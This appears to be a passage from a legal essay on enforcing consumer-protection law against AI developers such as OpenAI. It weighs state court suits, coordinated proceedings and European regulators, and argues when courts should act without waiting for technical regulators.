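But public enforcement can also fragment the law. Bernard and Hendrix note that nine state courts are now due to consider many of the same claims against OpenAI (counting Florida's case but not the later one in Texas). Nine judges and juries could disagree about whether ChatGPT is an unfair product. By contrast, California has combined many private lawsuits against OpenAI in one coordinated proceeding. Europe also divides supervision between many authorities, and Micklitz and Sartor warn that the number of authorities is overwhelming even before anyone goes to court.

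The risk of conflict is greatest when a duty requires technical judgement, such as how thoroughly a developer must test a model before release. Regulators should usually lead in these cases, and a court has good reason to wait for an investigation that is making progress. But a court needs no technical expertise to recognise a false professional title or an unlawful image. Waiting for a regulator would only prolong the harm, and a ruling is unlikely to disrupt technical supervision.
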